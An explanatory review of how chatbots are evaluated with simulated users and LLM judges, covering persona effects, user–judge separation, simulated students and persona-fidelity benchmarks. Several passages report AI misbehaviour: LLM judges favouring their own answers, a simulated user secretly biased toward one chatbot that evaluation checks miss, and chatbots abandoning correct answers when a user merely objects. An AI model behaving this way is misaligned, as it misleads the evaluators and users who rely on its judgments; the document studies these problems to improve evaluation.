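Suppose a simulated bicycle mechanic asks a chatbot about a scraping brake. The mechanic's precise questions might draw out better advice than a beginner's would. But if the mechanic then grades the advice for technical depth, the score might still be lower than the one a beginner would give. A tester who sees only the final score can't tell how much of it is due to the conversation and how much to the grading.

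IQA-EVAL has the same problem because the persona changes both the questioning and the grading. Separating their effects requires four conditions, with each type of user (expert or neutral) paired with each type of judge (expert or neutral). Li and colleagues ran only the two in which the user and judge match. The Expert's better ratings could therefore come entirely from the new grading instructions. This is more plausible because, judging by the question counts, the conversations did not generally become more like human ones.

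One of Li and colleagues' tests isolates the judge, though without a persona. GPT-3.5 graded conversations that people had held with the chatbots, and its ratings correlated with those people's own ratings at only 0.306 for helpfulness and 0.424 for fluency. For conversations that GPT-3.5 had conducted itself, the correlations were 0.621 and 0.523. Li and colleagues suggest that the judge and the people focused on different things. Individual ratings also vary widely between people, which would lower the correlation even for a good judge. In either case, the higher correlations are not evidence that the judge can tell how a particular person experienced a conversation.

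The judge also has the correct answer, which people taking the quiz did not. A chatbot that confidently gives a wrong answer may seem helpful to someone who believes it, but a judge with the answer can see the mistake. The effect of this advantage is hard to detect for the three chatbots in the comparison because people also found the more accurate ones more helpful. Jumbo, the fourth model in the human study, was an exception, but Li and colleagues left it out. People answered 54% of questions correctly with Jumbo, slightly more than with TextBabbage or Davinci, but rated it the least helpful of the four, at 3.26. Including Jumbo would have been a good test of whether the judge was reproducing people's opinions or rewarding correct answers.

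A judge who knows the answer may still be useful, because users' approval can be a poor guide to whether the job was done. In *GAUGE* (2026), three people rated 150 customer service conversations from the successor to τ-bench. Two language models reproduced their satisfaction ratings well, with correlations of about 0.83 and 0.85. But satisfaction and perceived helpfulness were almost useless for predicting whether the chatbot had completed the task. When the researchers deliberately made a chatbot worse in several ways, the version people liked best was one whose conversation broke off mid-task. A tester has to decide whether the score should measure the user's opinion or the result. IQA-EVAL's helpfulness rating mixes the two by asking for a user's opinion from a judge who can see the answer.

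### Separating the user from the judge

Later studies have separated the roles of user and judge more clearly. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which people used nine chatbots for maths tutoring or for writing documents, then had GPT-4o imitate those people. GPT-4o also did the grading, in a separate role. Giving the simulated user a detailed profile, which the judge did not see, raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. Changing the user can therefore improve agreement even when the grading instructions stay the same. In tutoring, the profiles also cut the simulated user's average message from about 90 words to 24, closer to the human average of 16.

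Dou and colleagues first checked the judge on the human conversations, where its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for documents. These figures are much higher than those in IQA-EVAL partly because they compare averages for groups of conversations, which smooths out differences between individuals. A weakness of the study is that the profiles came from the same conversations whose ratings the simulation was meant to reproduce. A user who was curt because the chatbot was bad could be given a profile that describes a curt person. The simulated user would then be curt with the same chatbot because of the profile rather than the quality of the chatbot's help.

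Jung and Na (2026), in *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, began by combining the same roles as IQA-EVAL, then separated them. They gave language models 32 personas, including a company's technology chief and a first-year college student, and had each persona talk to chatbots and grade them from 0 to 1. The personas can grade the same answer very differently. In one illustration, the technology chief gives a generic troubleshooting guide 0.4 because it ignores the error code in the question, while a student finds the guide easy to follow and gives it 0.8.

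The difference was much smaller when averaged over 960 conversations, with experts giving 0.807 and novices 0.837. Another model graded all the transcripts without seeing the personas or the original scores. It gave the experts' conversations 0.909 and the novices' 0.934, so most of the gap remained when the persona had no part in the grading. Jung and Na conclude that experts ask harder questions, which expose more of a chatbot's weaknesses. In one pair of conversations about intermittent timeouts, the expert opens by describing the services involved and the timing of the failures, while the novice says only that the account keeps timing out.

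The evidence is good but has two weaknesses. The second judge wasn't shown the persona, but it did read the user's messages, so it may have graded the chatbot more strictly when the user sounded like an expert. It was also the same model that had played the personas in half the conversations. A smaller experiment on three tasks also supports the conclusion. When Jung and Na used a weaker model to play the personas, the gap between experts and novices shrank from 0.35 standard deviations to 0.02. When they used weaker models for the scoring instead, the gap was still 0.30.

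A persona seems unnecessary for some kinds of grading. In *AutoSim*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) had a language model judge the results of 12 search systems and compared its ranking with one based on expert assessments. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Agreement was 0.72 with a persona and 0.79 without one. The simulated searcher's messages averaged 37.5 words, compared with 12.8 for real users. Much as in IQA-EVAL, good rankings did not come with realistic behaviour. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared six simulated users and also found that the one that ranked chatbots most accurately was not the one that behaved most like real users.

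A persona may be more useful for grading whether a conversation was satisfying than whether a passage answers a question, because satisfaction depends more on the user. But people find it hard to judge satisfaction on someone else's behalf. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators read pairs of conversations and chose the chatbot that the user would have found more satisfying, or said the two were about the same. They agreed with one another only 47.4% of the time. The language models used as judges agreed with the annotators 59.0% of the time.

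Examples of a real person's ratings may be a better basis for a grading persona than a one-line description. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gives the judge examples of one evaluator's past ratings. This improved its predictions of that evaluator's helpfulness ratings in 50 of the 64 combinations of models and settings tested, and of harmlessness ratings in 43. Without the examples, the judge predicted helpfulness ratings correctly about half the time, compared with a third for guessing.

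Another solution is to fix the grading criteria before introducing the persona. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the persona to the chatbot instead of the user, but they faced the same risk that the persona would change the grading standard as well as the behaviour. They wrote a checklist from a persona-free version of each request and used it to grade the answers given with and without the persona. IQA-EVAL could similarly use the neutral user's instructions to grade the Expert's conversations.

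### Self-preference

A language model may also favour its own answers when it acts as the judge. Li and colleagues faced this problem when they used GPT-3.5 to question and grade five newer chatbots, including GPT-3.5 itself. On questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, it gave itself 4.72 for helpfulness, less than it gave Claude (4.82) or GPT-4 (4.78), but it could still have rated itself more highly than it deserved.

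Li and colleagues checked for self-preference in two ways. First, they told the judge to be impartial, which lowered GPT-3.5's rating of itself only from 4.72 to 4.68. This is weak evidence against bias, because a biased judge might not follow the instruction. Second, they had GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5 all grade the same conversations and averaged the scores. The correlation with human ratings rose slightly, from 0.510 to 0.533 when GPT-3.5 had asked the questions and from 0.613 to 0.624 when GPT-4 had. They conclude that self-preference has a limited effect on their results.

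However, the second check did not directly test self-preference, because it used the three older chatbots and none of the judges graded its own answers. It did show how much the scores depend on the judge. GPT-4 gave the conversations it had held with Davinci an average of 2.10 for helpfulness, while the three judges together gave the same conversations 3.53, almost exactly the human rating.

The choice of model can also change how the chatbots rank. On a set of real questions people had asked about Wikipedia articles, Claude 3 rated Llama 2 the most helpful of four chatbots, at 4.90, while GPT-4 rated it the least helpful, at 3.20. Claude 3's ratings of the four chatbots were nearly the same, ranging from 4.84 to 4.90. Each model generated its own questions and graded the answers, so the disagreement could come from the questions or the grading.

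More recent benchmarks usually try to use different models for the different roles. Jung and Na used personas from a model made by a different company than the chatbot under test. Dou and colleagues compared five possible judges and found no sign that any of them favoured its own documents. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), which tests 17 chatbots, gives the persona to the simulated user and the marking criteria to the judge, but uses Gemini 3.1 Pro for both, so the judge grades conversations in which it wrote half the messages. The paper repeats the grading with a DeepSeek model to see how much this matters.

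Replacing the judge doesn't help if the simulated user is biased. Zhou and colleagues instructed a simulated user to favour a particular chatbot by excusing its errors, accepting imperfect work and giving it warmer feedback. This changed the chatbots' scores and rankings, but four existing sets of checks for simulated users, including the one from SimulatorArena, failed to detect it. Their own check, which compares the resulting ranking with one based on real users' reactions, detected the bias when it affected every conversation with the favoured chatbot, but did little better than chance when it affected only a tenth of them. An independent judge reading one of these conversations would see a seemingly satisfied user and could easily credit the chatbot for it.

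## Turning a description into behaviour: traits, rules and limits on knowledge

IQA-EVAL turned its simulated user into an expert by changing one sentence of its instructions. Other testers write pages of instructions, convert numerical traits into text or train a model on real users' messages. These methods give more control over how the simulated user writes and what it reveals. Making a model behave as if it didn't know something has proved much harder.

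### From one line to 23 traits

The simplest persona is a one-line role. For the bicycle test, it might be "You are a beginner who has never repaired a bicycle." The model has to invent everything else, including how patient the beginner is and which bicycle parts they can name.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for different people, uses a slightly longer prompt that separates the person from the task. The prompt gives the simulated user a profile, a goal and some rules. The model has to stay in character and let the traits shape its "choices and language naturally", without announcing that it is playing a role. For comparison, *PersonaCUABench* also uses a neutral user with the same rules but no profile, whose role is just "You are a person."

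*A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues, 2026) describes each user with 23 values in three tiers. The first tier has six demographic categories, such as age bracket, device and command of the language. The second has twelve behavioural traits, such as patience, assertiveness and knowledge of the subject, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The third has five emotional states, such as frustration and trust, which depend partly on the situation.

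Eight named profiles supply the starting values for the behavioural traits. A program then adds random noise, so that two users with the same profile are not identical:

tᵢ = clip(tᵢ^base + εᵢ, 0, 1), with εᵢ ~ N(0, 0.08²)

Here tᵢ^base is the profile's value for trait i, εᵢ is the noise, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. The program labels each value low (below 0.35), medium, or high (0.70 and above), and adds a written instruction for that label to the language model's prompt in place of the numbers. High assertiveness, for example, becomes "Direct, demanding, knows what they want, may be blunt".

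Seven rules then apply to pairs of traits. If digital literacy and knowledge of the subject are both at least 0.70, the prompt describes the user as asking specific, technical questions. If patience is at most 0.40 and assertiveness is at least 0.60, it describes the user as escalating quickly when blocked. The "tech-savvy" profile starts at 0.95 for digital literacy and 0.85 for knowledge, so the first rule applies to about 97% of its users.

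The situation changes the user's emotional states. For example, a payment dispute adds 0.25 to frustration and subtracts 0.20 from trust. These values stay fixed, so the prompt does not make the user angrier when the chatbot fails. A separate setting controls how clearly the user states the problem. Its vaguest level bans specialist vocabulary from the first message, which might be "hey something weird happened with that charge".

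Khedar and colleagues generated 64,698 conversations and had a language model score them. In the largest of their three collections, with 49,331 conversations, the chatbot achieved the user's goal 51.2% of the time with the budget-conscious profile and 67.0% with "tier 1", whose users are knowledgeable and compliant. The researchers see this 15.8-point spread as evidence that the traits change the outcome, and they say it reflects real differences between customers. But they don't say whether every profile faced the same tasks, and in one of the smaller collections the "curious" profile had harder ones. They also have not yet had people assess how realistic the simulated messages are.

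Their test of the emotional states has a similar weakness. The same "power user" questioned or rejected the chatbot's replies 23% more often in a payment dispute than at a checkout. But a customer has more to object to in a dispute, so the difference can't be attributed to the extra frustration alone. Running the same dispute with and without the emotional adjustment would isolate its effect.

The effects of persona and vagueness do not appear to be additive, although the researchers describe them that way. When the request changed from simple to vague, the tech-savvy profile's score fell 17.3 points (from 72.1% to 54.8%) and the error-prone profile's fell 24.7 (from 61.2% to 36.5%). Vague requests seem to lower scores more when the user also makes mistakes.

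### Policies for uncooperative users

A behaviour policy specifies what the simulated user does, whereas a trait such as "low patience" leaves the model to infer how an impatient person would behave. With a policy for impatience, the user might leave the order number out of the first message, or answer only one of the chatbot's questions at a time. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a program that writes such policies and an automated search that improves the program.

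The search starts with four traits: terse, sceptical, frustrated and ambiguous. For each task, a language model proposes five to ten people who differ in these traits, then expands each one into a policy of 150 to 250 words. The policy changes how the user communicates but not the goal or the facts. The simulated users talk to a chatbot, and the search scores the conversations. Another language model then edits the program and can rewrite its prompts or replace the traits. After up to 70 rounds, the resulting personas included a distracted commuter, a sceptic worried about privacy and a forgetful elderly person. Some sent messages in fragments, and some pushed back against the chatbot.

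The score that guides the search has two parts:

M = λ_h · P(human) + λ_b · coverage, with λ_h + λ_b = 1

P(human) is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a real person wrote the user's messages. The classifier uses 19 features, including message length, politeness and how often the user pushes back. Coverage measures how well the whole group of simulated users matches the real ones. It falls if some real users have no simulated counterpart, or if some simulated users don't resemble any real user. Without coverage, the search could produce ten copies of one convincing customer. The weights λ_h and λ_b set the balance between the two parts.

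The search made the simulated customers write much more like real people. In a test on retail tasks, the default customers averaged 54.6 words per message, those with the new policies 11.4 and real people 9.2. People who read retail conversations thought the user was human 80.4% of the time with the new policies, 80.0% with real users and 46.5% with the default simulation.

Simulated users can pass as human to a classifier without closely matching how real users behave. On tasks from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the classifier gave the new simulated users a score of 0.990 and real people 0.989. On a separate measure of how closely their average behaviour matched that of real users, the simulated users scored only 49.7%, compared with 81.4% for a sample of people. The classifier had learned to tell real users from the default simulation, so it could easily miss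 other kinds of unrealistic behaviour.

The researchers then trained two versions of a customer service agent, based on Gemma 4, on conversations with simulated users. They trained one version only with default users and the other with a mixture that included the new personas. The table shows success rates on 40 retail tasks. The difficult users come from a different study and are sceptical, incoherent, impatient or confused.

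| Agent's training | Default user | Difficult users (average) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 18.1% |
| Default users | 67.5% | 21.3% |
| Default users and new personas | 75.0% | 25.0% |

The difficult users cut the untrained agent's success rate by almost three quarters. Training with the new personas helped a little. The agent trained this way succeeded on only three more tasks than the other trained agent with the default user and only six more out of 160 with the difficult users. Five of those six were with the confused user.

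In 239 live chats with 36 people, the agent trained with the new personas completed 36.4% of tasks and the other agent completed 29.5%. The researchers correctly report this as a 23% relative improvement. The absolute difference is 6.9 percentage points, with a standard error of about six points, so it could easily be due to chance. The agent trained with the new personas also took unwanted actions in fewer chats (10.2% versus 18.6%), which is somewhat stronger evidence of a difference between the agents.

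Some testers make the simulated user difficult in order to find faults. *ChatChecker* (Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné, 2025) uses a language model to write both ordinary personas and "challenging" ones, which are meant to push the chatbot to its limits while still behaving like people. It counts breakdowns, the points where a conversation becomes hard to continue. Ten conversations with an assistant that helps people set goals contained an average of 4.2 breakdowns with ordinary personas and 30.8 with challenging ones. For a tourist information chatbot, breakdowns rose only from 22.6 to 25.2, but crashes rose from 1.6 to 4.0 per ten conversations.

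The exact numbers are doubtful because GPT-4o did the counting, and it had misclassified about a third of the messages in an English test set. The challenging simulated users also had a more varied vocabulary than real people. These problems don't matter much to a developer who only wants a list of crashes to fix.

### Models trained on the user's side

All these methods steer a model whose developers trained it to be a helpful assistant. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) introduced UserLM, a model trained on WildChat conversations to predict the user's next message rather than the assistant's. During training, UserLM also received a short summary of what the user wanted, so a tester can later give it a goal. It learned to produce an end marker where the real user had stopped writing, so it can end a conversation without a fixed limit on turns.

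A model trained this way can learn the short, careless style of real messages without instructions, but it gives testers less control over the type of user. UserLM takes a goal as its input, with no separate place for a persona, and its training examples come from whoever used the chatbot. A tester who needs beginners would have to describe them in the goal, which may not work, or collect enough beginners' messages to train another model.

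The prompts in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) show how training can replace instructions. The trained student receives one sentence stating that it is trying to solve a maths problem and wants help from a tutor. The untrained student receives a paragraph, with instructions to keep its messages short and let the teacher guide it. One version adds that it is "best if you collaborate with the teacher" because there will be a test at the end, so a tutor tested with that prompt would face an unusually cooperative student.

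### A beginner who knows the answer

A model that plays a beginner still has all its knowledge. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes how models struggle to "unknow" things when a persona requires it. Older simulated pupils had much less surplus knowledge to suppress, because they typically relied on a model of the subject that developers had built by hand. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions two of these pupils, SimStudent and Betty's Brain, which real students taught in order to learn the material themselves.

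In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) used a reading test to measure how realistically language models imitate children. They had 71,789 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11. They gave six models the same texts and questions, and told them to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who "may not always answer correctly". The real pupils used for comparison answered 68.7% of questions correctly. The models averaged between 95.6% and 98.5%, and almost every simulated pupil had a near-perfect score. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the real pupils' than any model did. Within each model family, the more capable model was usually less realistic.

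Restricting the model's access to the text worked better than asking it to make mistakes. Balog and Bakken had the model read the text and note down at most four facts, then removed the text and had it answer from its notes. The gap between simulated and real pupils' average scores shrank from 27.9 points to 3.7 for Llama-3.3-70B, and from 28.7 to 12.9 for GPT-5.4.

The simulated pupils now made about the right number of mistakes, but often on the wrong questions. The correlation between which questions real pupils found hard and which the limited Llama model found hard was 0.30, compared with 0.90 between two groups of real pupils. Random guessing reached 0.41, probably because questions with several boxes to tick are hard for both guessers and children. For testing a chatbot, the kind of mistake matters as much as the number. A simulated bicycle beginner who knows what a brake caliper is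 but can't find the back wheel is unrealistic, even if the total number of mistakes is right.

A more precise persona lists what the user knows and what they get wrong. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026) aims to keep some skills while suppressing others. For example, a child who hasn't learned to borrow in subtraction might answer 63 to 82 − 25, by taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, but should still be able to add.

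In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) examined 130 conversations between teachers and simulated pupils with such profiles. They chose only conversations in which the pupil had broken its profile at least once, so the sample can show what kinds of violations occurred but not how common they are. In the subtraction lessons, 66.9% of the violations involved knowledge or methods that the pupil should not have had. In another 12.4%, the pupil was too aware of its own thinking, for instance by recognising its misconception.

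The researchers took cases where a simulated pupil had shown more ability than its persona allowed and tested whether it would happen again. With GPT-5.3, the model used in the original subtraction lessons, the teacher's question alone produced another violation 61.7% of the time. The rate was 88.3% when the model also received the original conversation as a series of messages, and 70.0% when it generated its own side of the conversation afresh. Some of the increase seems to come from the content of the original conversation. But the rate was still higher with a fresh conversation than with the question alone, so testers who check a persona only with isolated questions may underestimate how often it will break its limits.

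More capable models generally broke their profiles less often, the opposite of what Balog and Bakken found. This is possibly because these profiles gave the models specific misconceptions, which more capable models can maintain more reliably, whereas an instruction like "Act like a 10-year-old" gives a model little to follow. More reasoning didn't help, however. In conversations, GPT-5.5 broke the profile slightly more often with high reasoning effort than with none.

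Simulated students also tend to give up their mistakes too easily. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, gave each simulated student a wrong answer and then one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback explained the actual misconception, misaligned feedback explained a different one, and generic feedback said only that the answer was wrong. The researchers wanted students to correct themselves only after targeted feedback. Their Selective Flip Score measures this:

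SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of students who switch to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. A score of 1 means students switch only after targeted feedback, and 0 means the content of the feedback makes no difference on average. On a set of arithmetic problems, Llama-3.3-70B switched in 91% of cases after targeted feedback, 89% after misaligned feedback and 73% after generic feedback, for a score of 0.10. The figures for Qwen3-4B were 94%, 93% and 92%, for a score of 0.01. With either model as the student, a tutor that misdiagnosed every mistake would look almost as good as one that diagnosed them correctly.

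The test is hard because the prompt gave the model the wrong answer without the misconception behind it, so the model had to work out the misconception before it could defend it. A real child might also abandon an answer as soon as a teacher called it wrong, so a high score would show fidelity to a misconception but not necessarily realism. Do and colleagues trained models on examples of the behaviour they wanted, which raised the score by up to 0.56. GPT-4o-mini wrote those examples, so the training doesn't make the simulated students more realistic in any other respect.

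Knowledge that a simulated user is supposed to lack can still affect its answers, even if it never mentions that knowledge. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) paired obscure real products and organisations with invented ones that had similar names, such as psyllium husk and "psyllyer humb". They told each persona that it had never heard of any of them. When asked about 24 of the real items, the personas never claimed to know one. Yet in a larger experiment with five models, personas rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher than their invented counterparts on a seven-point scale.

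The effect is small and may not come entirely from knowledge of the item. "Husk" sounds more like a food supplement than "humb" does, and might sound that way even to a person who had never heard of either. For items with a bad record, the average difference was close to zero because opposite effects cancelled out. The personas rated real household chemicals with known hazards 0.57 points less safe than invented ones, but were 0.63 points more willing to buy from real companies with a bad record than from invented ones. Asking a persona what it knows, or checking only its average answers, could miss these effects.

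Adding more background to the prompt doesn't reliably make simulated users more realistic. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), simulated beginners gave longer, more coherent explanations of their reasoning than real learners did, and moved more directly towards a solution. Richer context made their explanations even more coherent and wordy.

Another approach is to keep a record of the user's knowledge outside the model. *KnowSim* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks each topic into concepts and notes which ones depend on others. The simulated user's knowledge of each concept is at one of four levels: unaware of it, struggling with it, partly understanding it or knowing it well. After each reply from the chatbot, a language model assesses how well the reply explained each concept, and fixed rules update the record. A good explanation moves a concept up one level,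 unless the user hasn't yet understood the concepts it depends on. Too many unfamiliar ideas at once slow learning. When writing the user's next message, the model can't bring up a concept that the user is unaware of.

The bicycle beginner might need to learn that "the axle rests in two slots" before understanding that "the wheel can sit crooked in the frame". A chatbot that opened with the crooked wheel would then have to explain the slots. The researchers compared the method with 705 conversations between people and chatbots. Where people's results differed noticeably between two chatbots or teaching styles, the simulation favoured the same one in 73–74% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. A language model still writes the messages and judges the explanations, so knowledge the simulated user shouldn't have can get into both, but the tester can check each message against the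 record.

### What an expert label adds

An expert persona raises the reverse problem, because calling a model an expert can't give it facts it lacks. The label may still lead the model to use more of the information it has. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reviews earlier work on expert roles for chatbots and finds mixed results. Some studies reported better reasoning and adaptation to a subject, while Zheng and colleagues found that personas did not reliably improve factual answers.

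*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a better-controlled comparison, in which several chatbot characters used the same model and tools and differed only in persona. They were equally accurate but had very different tones. The persona also influenced which facts they included, and so how complete their answers were.

These results concern the chatbot's persona, but a simulated user works much like one. A simulated expert cyclist may mention the axle and the position of the brake pads because the model already knows about them and the persona makes them seem relevant. If the test needs an expert who knows something the model doesn't, such as a fault found in only one make of frame, the tester has to supply that fact.

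A tester can check whether the expert label improves a simulated user's ability to solve the task by having the expert persona and the neutral user each attempt it without a chatbot. If both solve it equally often, the label has changed how the persona talks and perhaps which details it gives, but not its ability to solve the problem.

### When the persona changes the words but not the actions

A simulated user can sound like its persona and still act out of character. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 2,460 everyday tasks covering 867 traits. Each persona has hundreds of attributes, and the task never mentions the relevant one. For example, a vegan persona might have to choose dinner in a questionnaire, in a chat with an assistant, on a restaurant's website or in a desktop app. On the website, it passes only if everything in the final order is free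 of animal products.

The 20 models passed between 50.5% (DeepSeek V4 Flash) and 84.7% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the tasks. Most did worst in chats, where a scripted assistant keeps suggesting things the persona should refuse, such as "just one salmon night". The median pass rate for food preferences fell from 81.2% in questionnaires to 49.3% in chats, and for sport it fell from 66.7% to 34.4%.

The questionnaires and chats didn't always involve the same personas and situations, so Huang and colleagues also compared six OpenAI models on 140 situations that appeared in all four forms. GPT-6 Astra scored about the same in questionnaires and chats (85.0% and 85.7%), while the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna scored 15.7 points lower in chats than in questionnaires. Giving in therefore seems to be mainly a weakness of smaller models. A tester who chooses a cheap model for thousands of conversations may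 get simulated users who accept whatever the chatbot suggests. Even Astra passed all four versions of a situation only 64.3% of the time.

The benchmark counts every concession as a failure. This makes sense when a simulated vegan agrees to eat salmon, but it makes less sense for mild preferences, since a real football fan might well agree to try tennis.

Models also fail more often when a persona has several traits to maintain. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 72.1% of tasks that tested one trait but only 40.8% of those that tested several, usually three. Independent failures could explain this drop, since a model that keeps each trait 72.1% of the time would keep all three only 37% of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that traits interfere with one another. Even so, if a persona has ten important traits, few conversations are likely to get all ten right.

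A simulated user can also start to write like an assistant. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* cites evidence that models drift back towards their default assistant persona over long conversations. A simulated customer might, for example, ask the chatbot "how may I help", and *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* includes such phrases among its 19 features. Long, polite, well-organised messages that contain every detail the chatbot could need are also a sign, but they are harder to catch because each one is consistent with the persona's facts.

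### Checking persona fidelity

The most reliable checks compare the simulated user's behaviour with something definite. A program can check whether a vegan ordered meat or a customer gave the right order number. About four fifths of the checks in AgentPersonaBench are of this kind. For the bicycle beginner, a program could search the first message for words the persona isn't supposed to know.

Other violations require judgement. Xu and colleagues gave four language models the pupil's profile and asked whether each reply had broken it. At least three of the models agreed in 86% of cases. People who reviewed about 200 of these majority verdicts agreed with 81% of them. A single model may well be less reliable than the majority.

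Another useful test is to change something that should alter the simulated user's behaviour and see whether it does, as Do and colleagues did with three kinds of feedback. Someone testing a bicycle-repair chatbot could have it confidently suggest a wrong repair, such as replacing the brake cable. A simulated beginner should probably try it and report that the wheel still scrapes. If the beginner instead replies that the wheel must be crooked, the model has used knowledge that the persona lacks.

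One conversation is rarely enough to decide whether a persona works, because a simulated beginner who stays ignorant in one may diagnose the crooked wheel in the next. Huang and colleagues ran two models three times on the same tasks. The overall pass rate in chats hardly changed, but the verdicts on individual tasks often did. Cohen's kappa between runs was about 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

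## Changing the user while the task stays the same

Once a simulated user reliably plays its assigned role, a tester can measure how much the type of user affects the results. The cleanest way is a matched comparison, in which different users bring the same task and facts to the same chatbot. Without matching, a difference such as the 15.8-point spread between Khedar and colleagues' trait profiles may arise partly because some users had harder tasks.

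*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 chatbots on 806 tasks in six domains: 205 maths problems, 200 medical consultations, 132 customer service cases, 100 programming problems, 97 finance questions and 72 travel plans. Each domain has its own personas. For instance, patients differ in how much they trust the doctor and how readily they volunteer information, while some maths students want hints and others want demonstrations. Every task also has a neutral user, who knows the same facts but has no persona.

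### Who sees what

Each persona has a card with a description and a list of needs, which are things the user may ask for during the conversation. The chatbot never sees the card, so it has to work out from the messages what kind of person it is helping.

| Role | What it sees |
|---|---|
| Chatbot under test | The public task description, the conversation and any tools |
| Simulated user | The conversation, the facts this user knows and the persona |
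| Task judge | The finished conversation or program, with the tests, marking criteria or reference answer |
| Needs judge | The conversation, and the user's needs with criteria for meeting them |
| Fidelity auditor | The conversation, the persona and the facts this user knows |

In every domain except maths, all users with a given task send the same opening message and get the same first reply from the chatbot. This prevents one user from doing better just because the chatbot happened to start well. The maths students write their own opening messages, so comparisons between them include differences in how they first ask for help.

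A fixed opening message can clash with the persona. The finance questions often use expert language, which sounds odd coming from the "careful learner", who is new to finance. The auditor rejected 21.9% of this persona's conversations. In 336 of the 376 rejected conversations, the opening message was the only problem.

### Three separate scores

Deng and colleagues score task success, the user's needs and persona fidelity separately. The measure of task success depends on the domain. A program has to pass hidden tests, while a medical consultation earns points for covering what a doctor should ask about. The needs score covers only requests that the user made and the chatbot had a chance to answer. Each request earns 1 point if the chatbot met it, half a point if it partly met it and 0 otherwise. The fidelity audit checks the simulated user rather than the chatbot, so it doesn't affect either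 score. In the five domains where the audit gives a pass-or-fail verdict, about 96% of conversations passed.

A chatbot can solve the task without giving the kind of help the user wanted. One maths student asked GPT-6 Luna for a hint about adding up the multiples of 3 between 100 and 200. The student wanted to set up the sum, but Luna wrote out the whole expression, 33 × (102 + 198) / 2, which was correct but left only the arithmetic to do. All 20 chatbots scored higher for demonstrations than for hints, with averages of 86.6 and 75.3.

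The reverse also happens. In one finance task, an oil producer asks which product a bank probably offered to protect it against falling prices. GPT-6 Astra correctly named a put option, which guarantees a minimum selling price. When a "confident contrarian" user questioned this without offering new facts, Astra withdrew its answer. Its task score was 53.4, compared with 64.8 with the neutral user, but the needs judge gave it full marks for responding to the objection. Of the 17 chatbots that gave the neutral user the expert answer, 16 abandoned it when the contrarian challenged them. Some of these withdrawals are defensible, because other products can also protect against falling prices. A single combined score would have hidden the withdrawals.

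### Different scores, different rankings

The table shows five of the 20 chatbots, with their ranks in brackets. The task average covers every domain except travel, where a chatbot earns points only by recording a final choice, even though some users ask it to wait.

| Chatbot | Task average | Health tasks | Customer service tasks | Needs average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.53 (1st) | 59.87 | 85.81 | 86.72 (5th) |
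| GPT-6 Astra | 77.66 (3rd) | 59.00 | 82.71 | 91.27 (1st) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.66 (8th) | 45.72 | 94.15 | 80.89 (15th) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69.58 (15th) | 41.00 | 82.23 | 89.05 (2nd) |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.23 (20th) | 62.28 | 22.66 | 72.69 (19th) |

MiniMax M3 has the highest health score of all 20 chatbots and the lowest task average. The health tasks reward answers that cover many points, whereas the customer service tasks require the chatbot to follow a written procedure exactly. MiniMax M3 reached the right decision in 82.2% of customer service conversations but often skipped a required look-up. It also ran with its reasoning turned off, so its low average may understate its ability.

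GPT-6 Sol shows the opposite pattern. It is very good at doing what patients ask, with a needs score of 98.54 in health, but often fails to find out what they haven't mentioned. One patient with an eye problem wanted to focus on what to do next. Sol gave that advice without asking about several relevant details, so it got full marks for needs but only 26.92 for the task.

The needs ranking is less reliable than the task ranking. OpenAI models take six of the top seven places, but an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, played most of the users and did most of the judging. Luna's judgments may be biased toward OpenAI models, or toward the shorter replies those models tend to give. The scores are also based on very different numbers of conversations. In programming, Astra's needs score of 96.49 comes from only 24 of a possible 600, while each Gemini model's score comes from all 600.

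### Calculating a persona effect

A persona effect is the average difference between the persona's score and the neutral user's score on the same tasks. For n tasks, it is

D = (1/n) Σ (Pᵢ − Nᵢ)

where Pᵢ is the persona's score on task i and Nᵢ is the neutral user's. If a task has several runs, Pᵢ and Nᵢ are averages over those runs.

The numbers below are invented. A bicycle-repair chatbot helps a neutral user and a beginner with five problems, four times each.

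| Problem | Neutral user | Beginner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping brake | 4 of 4 solved | 1 of 4 solved | −0.75 |
| Slipping chain | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 |
| Flat tyre | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Loose handlebars | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | −0.25 |
| Skipping gears | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | −0.50 |

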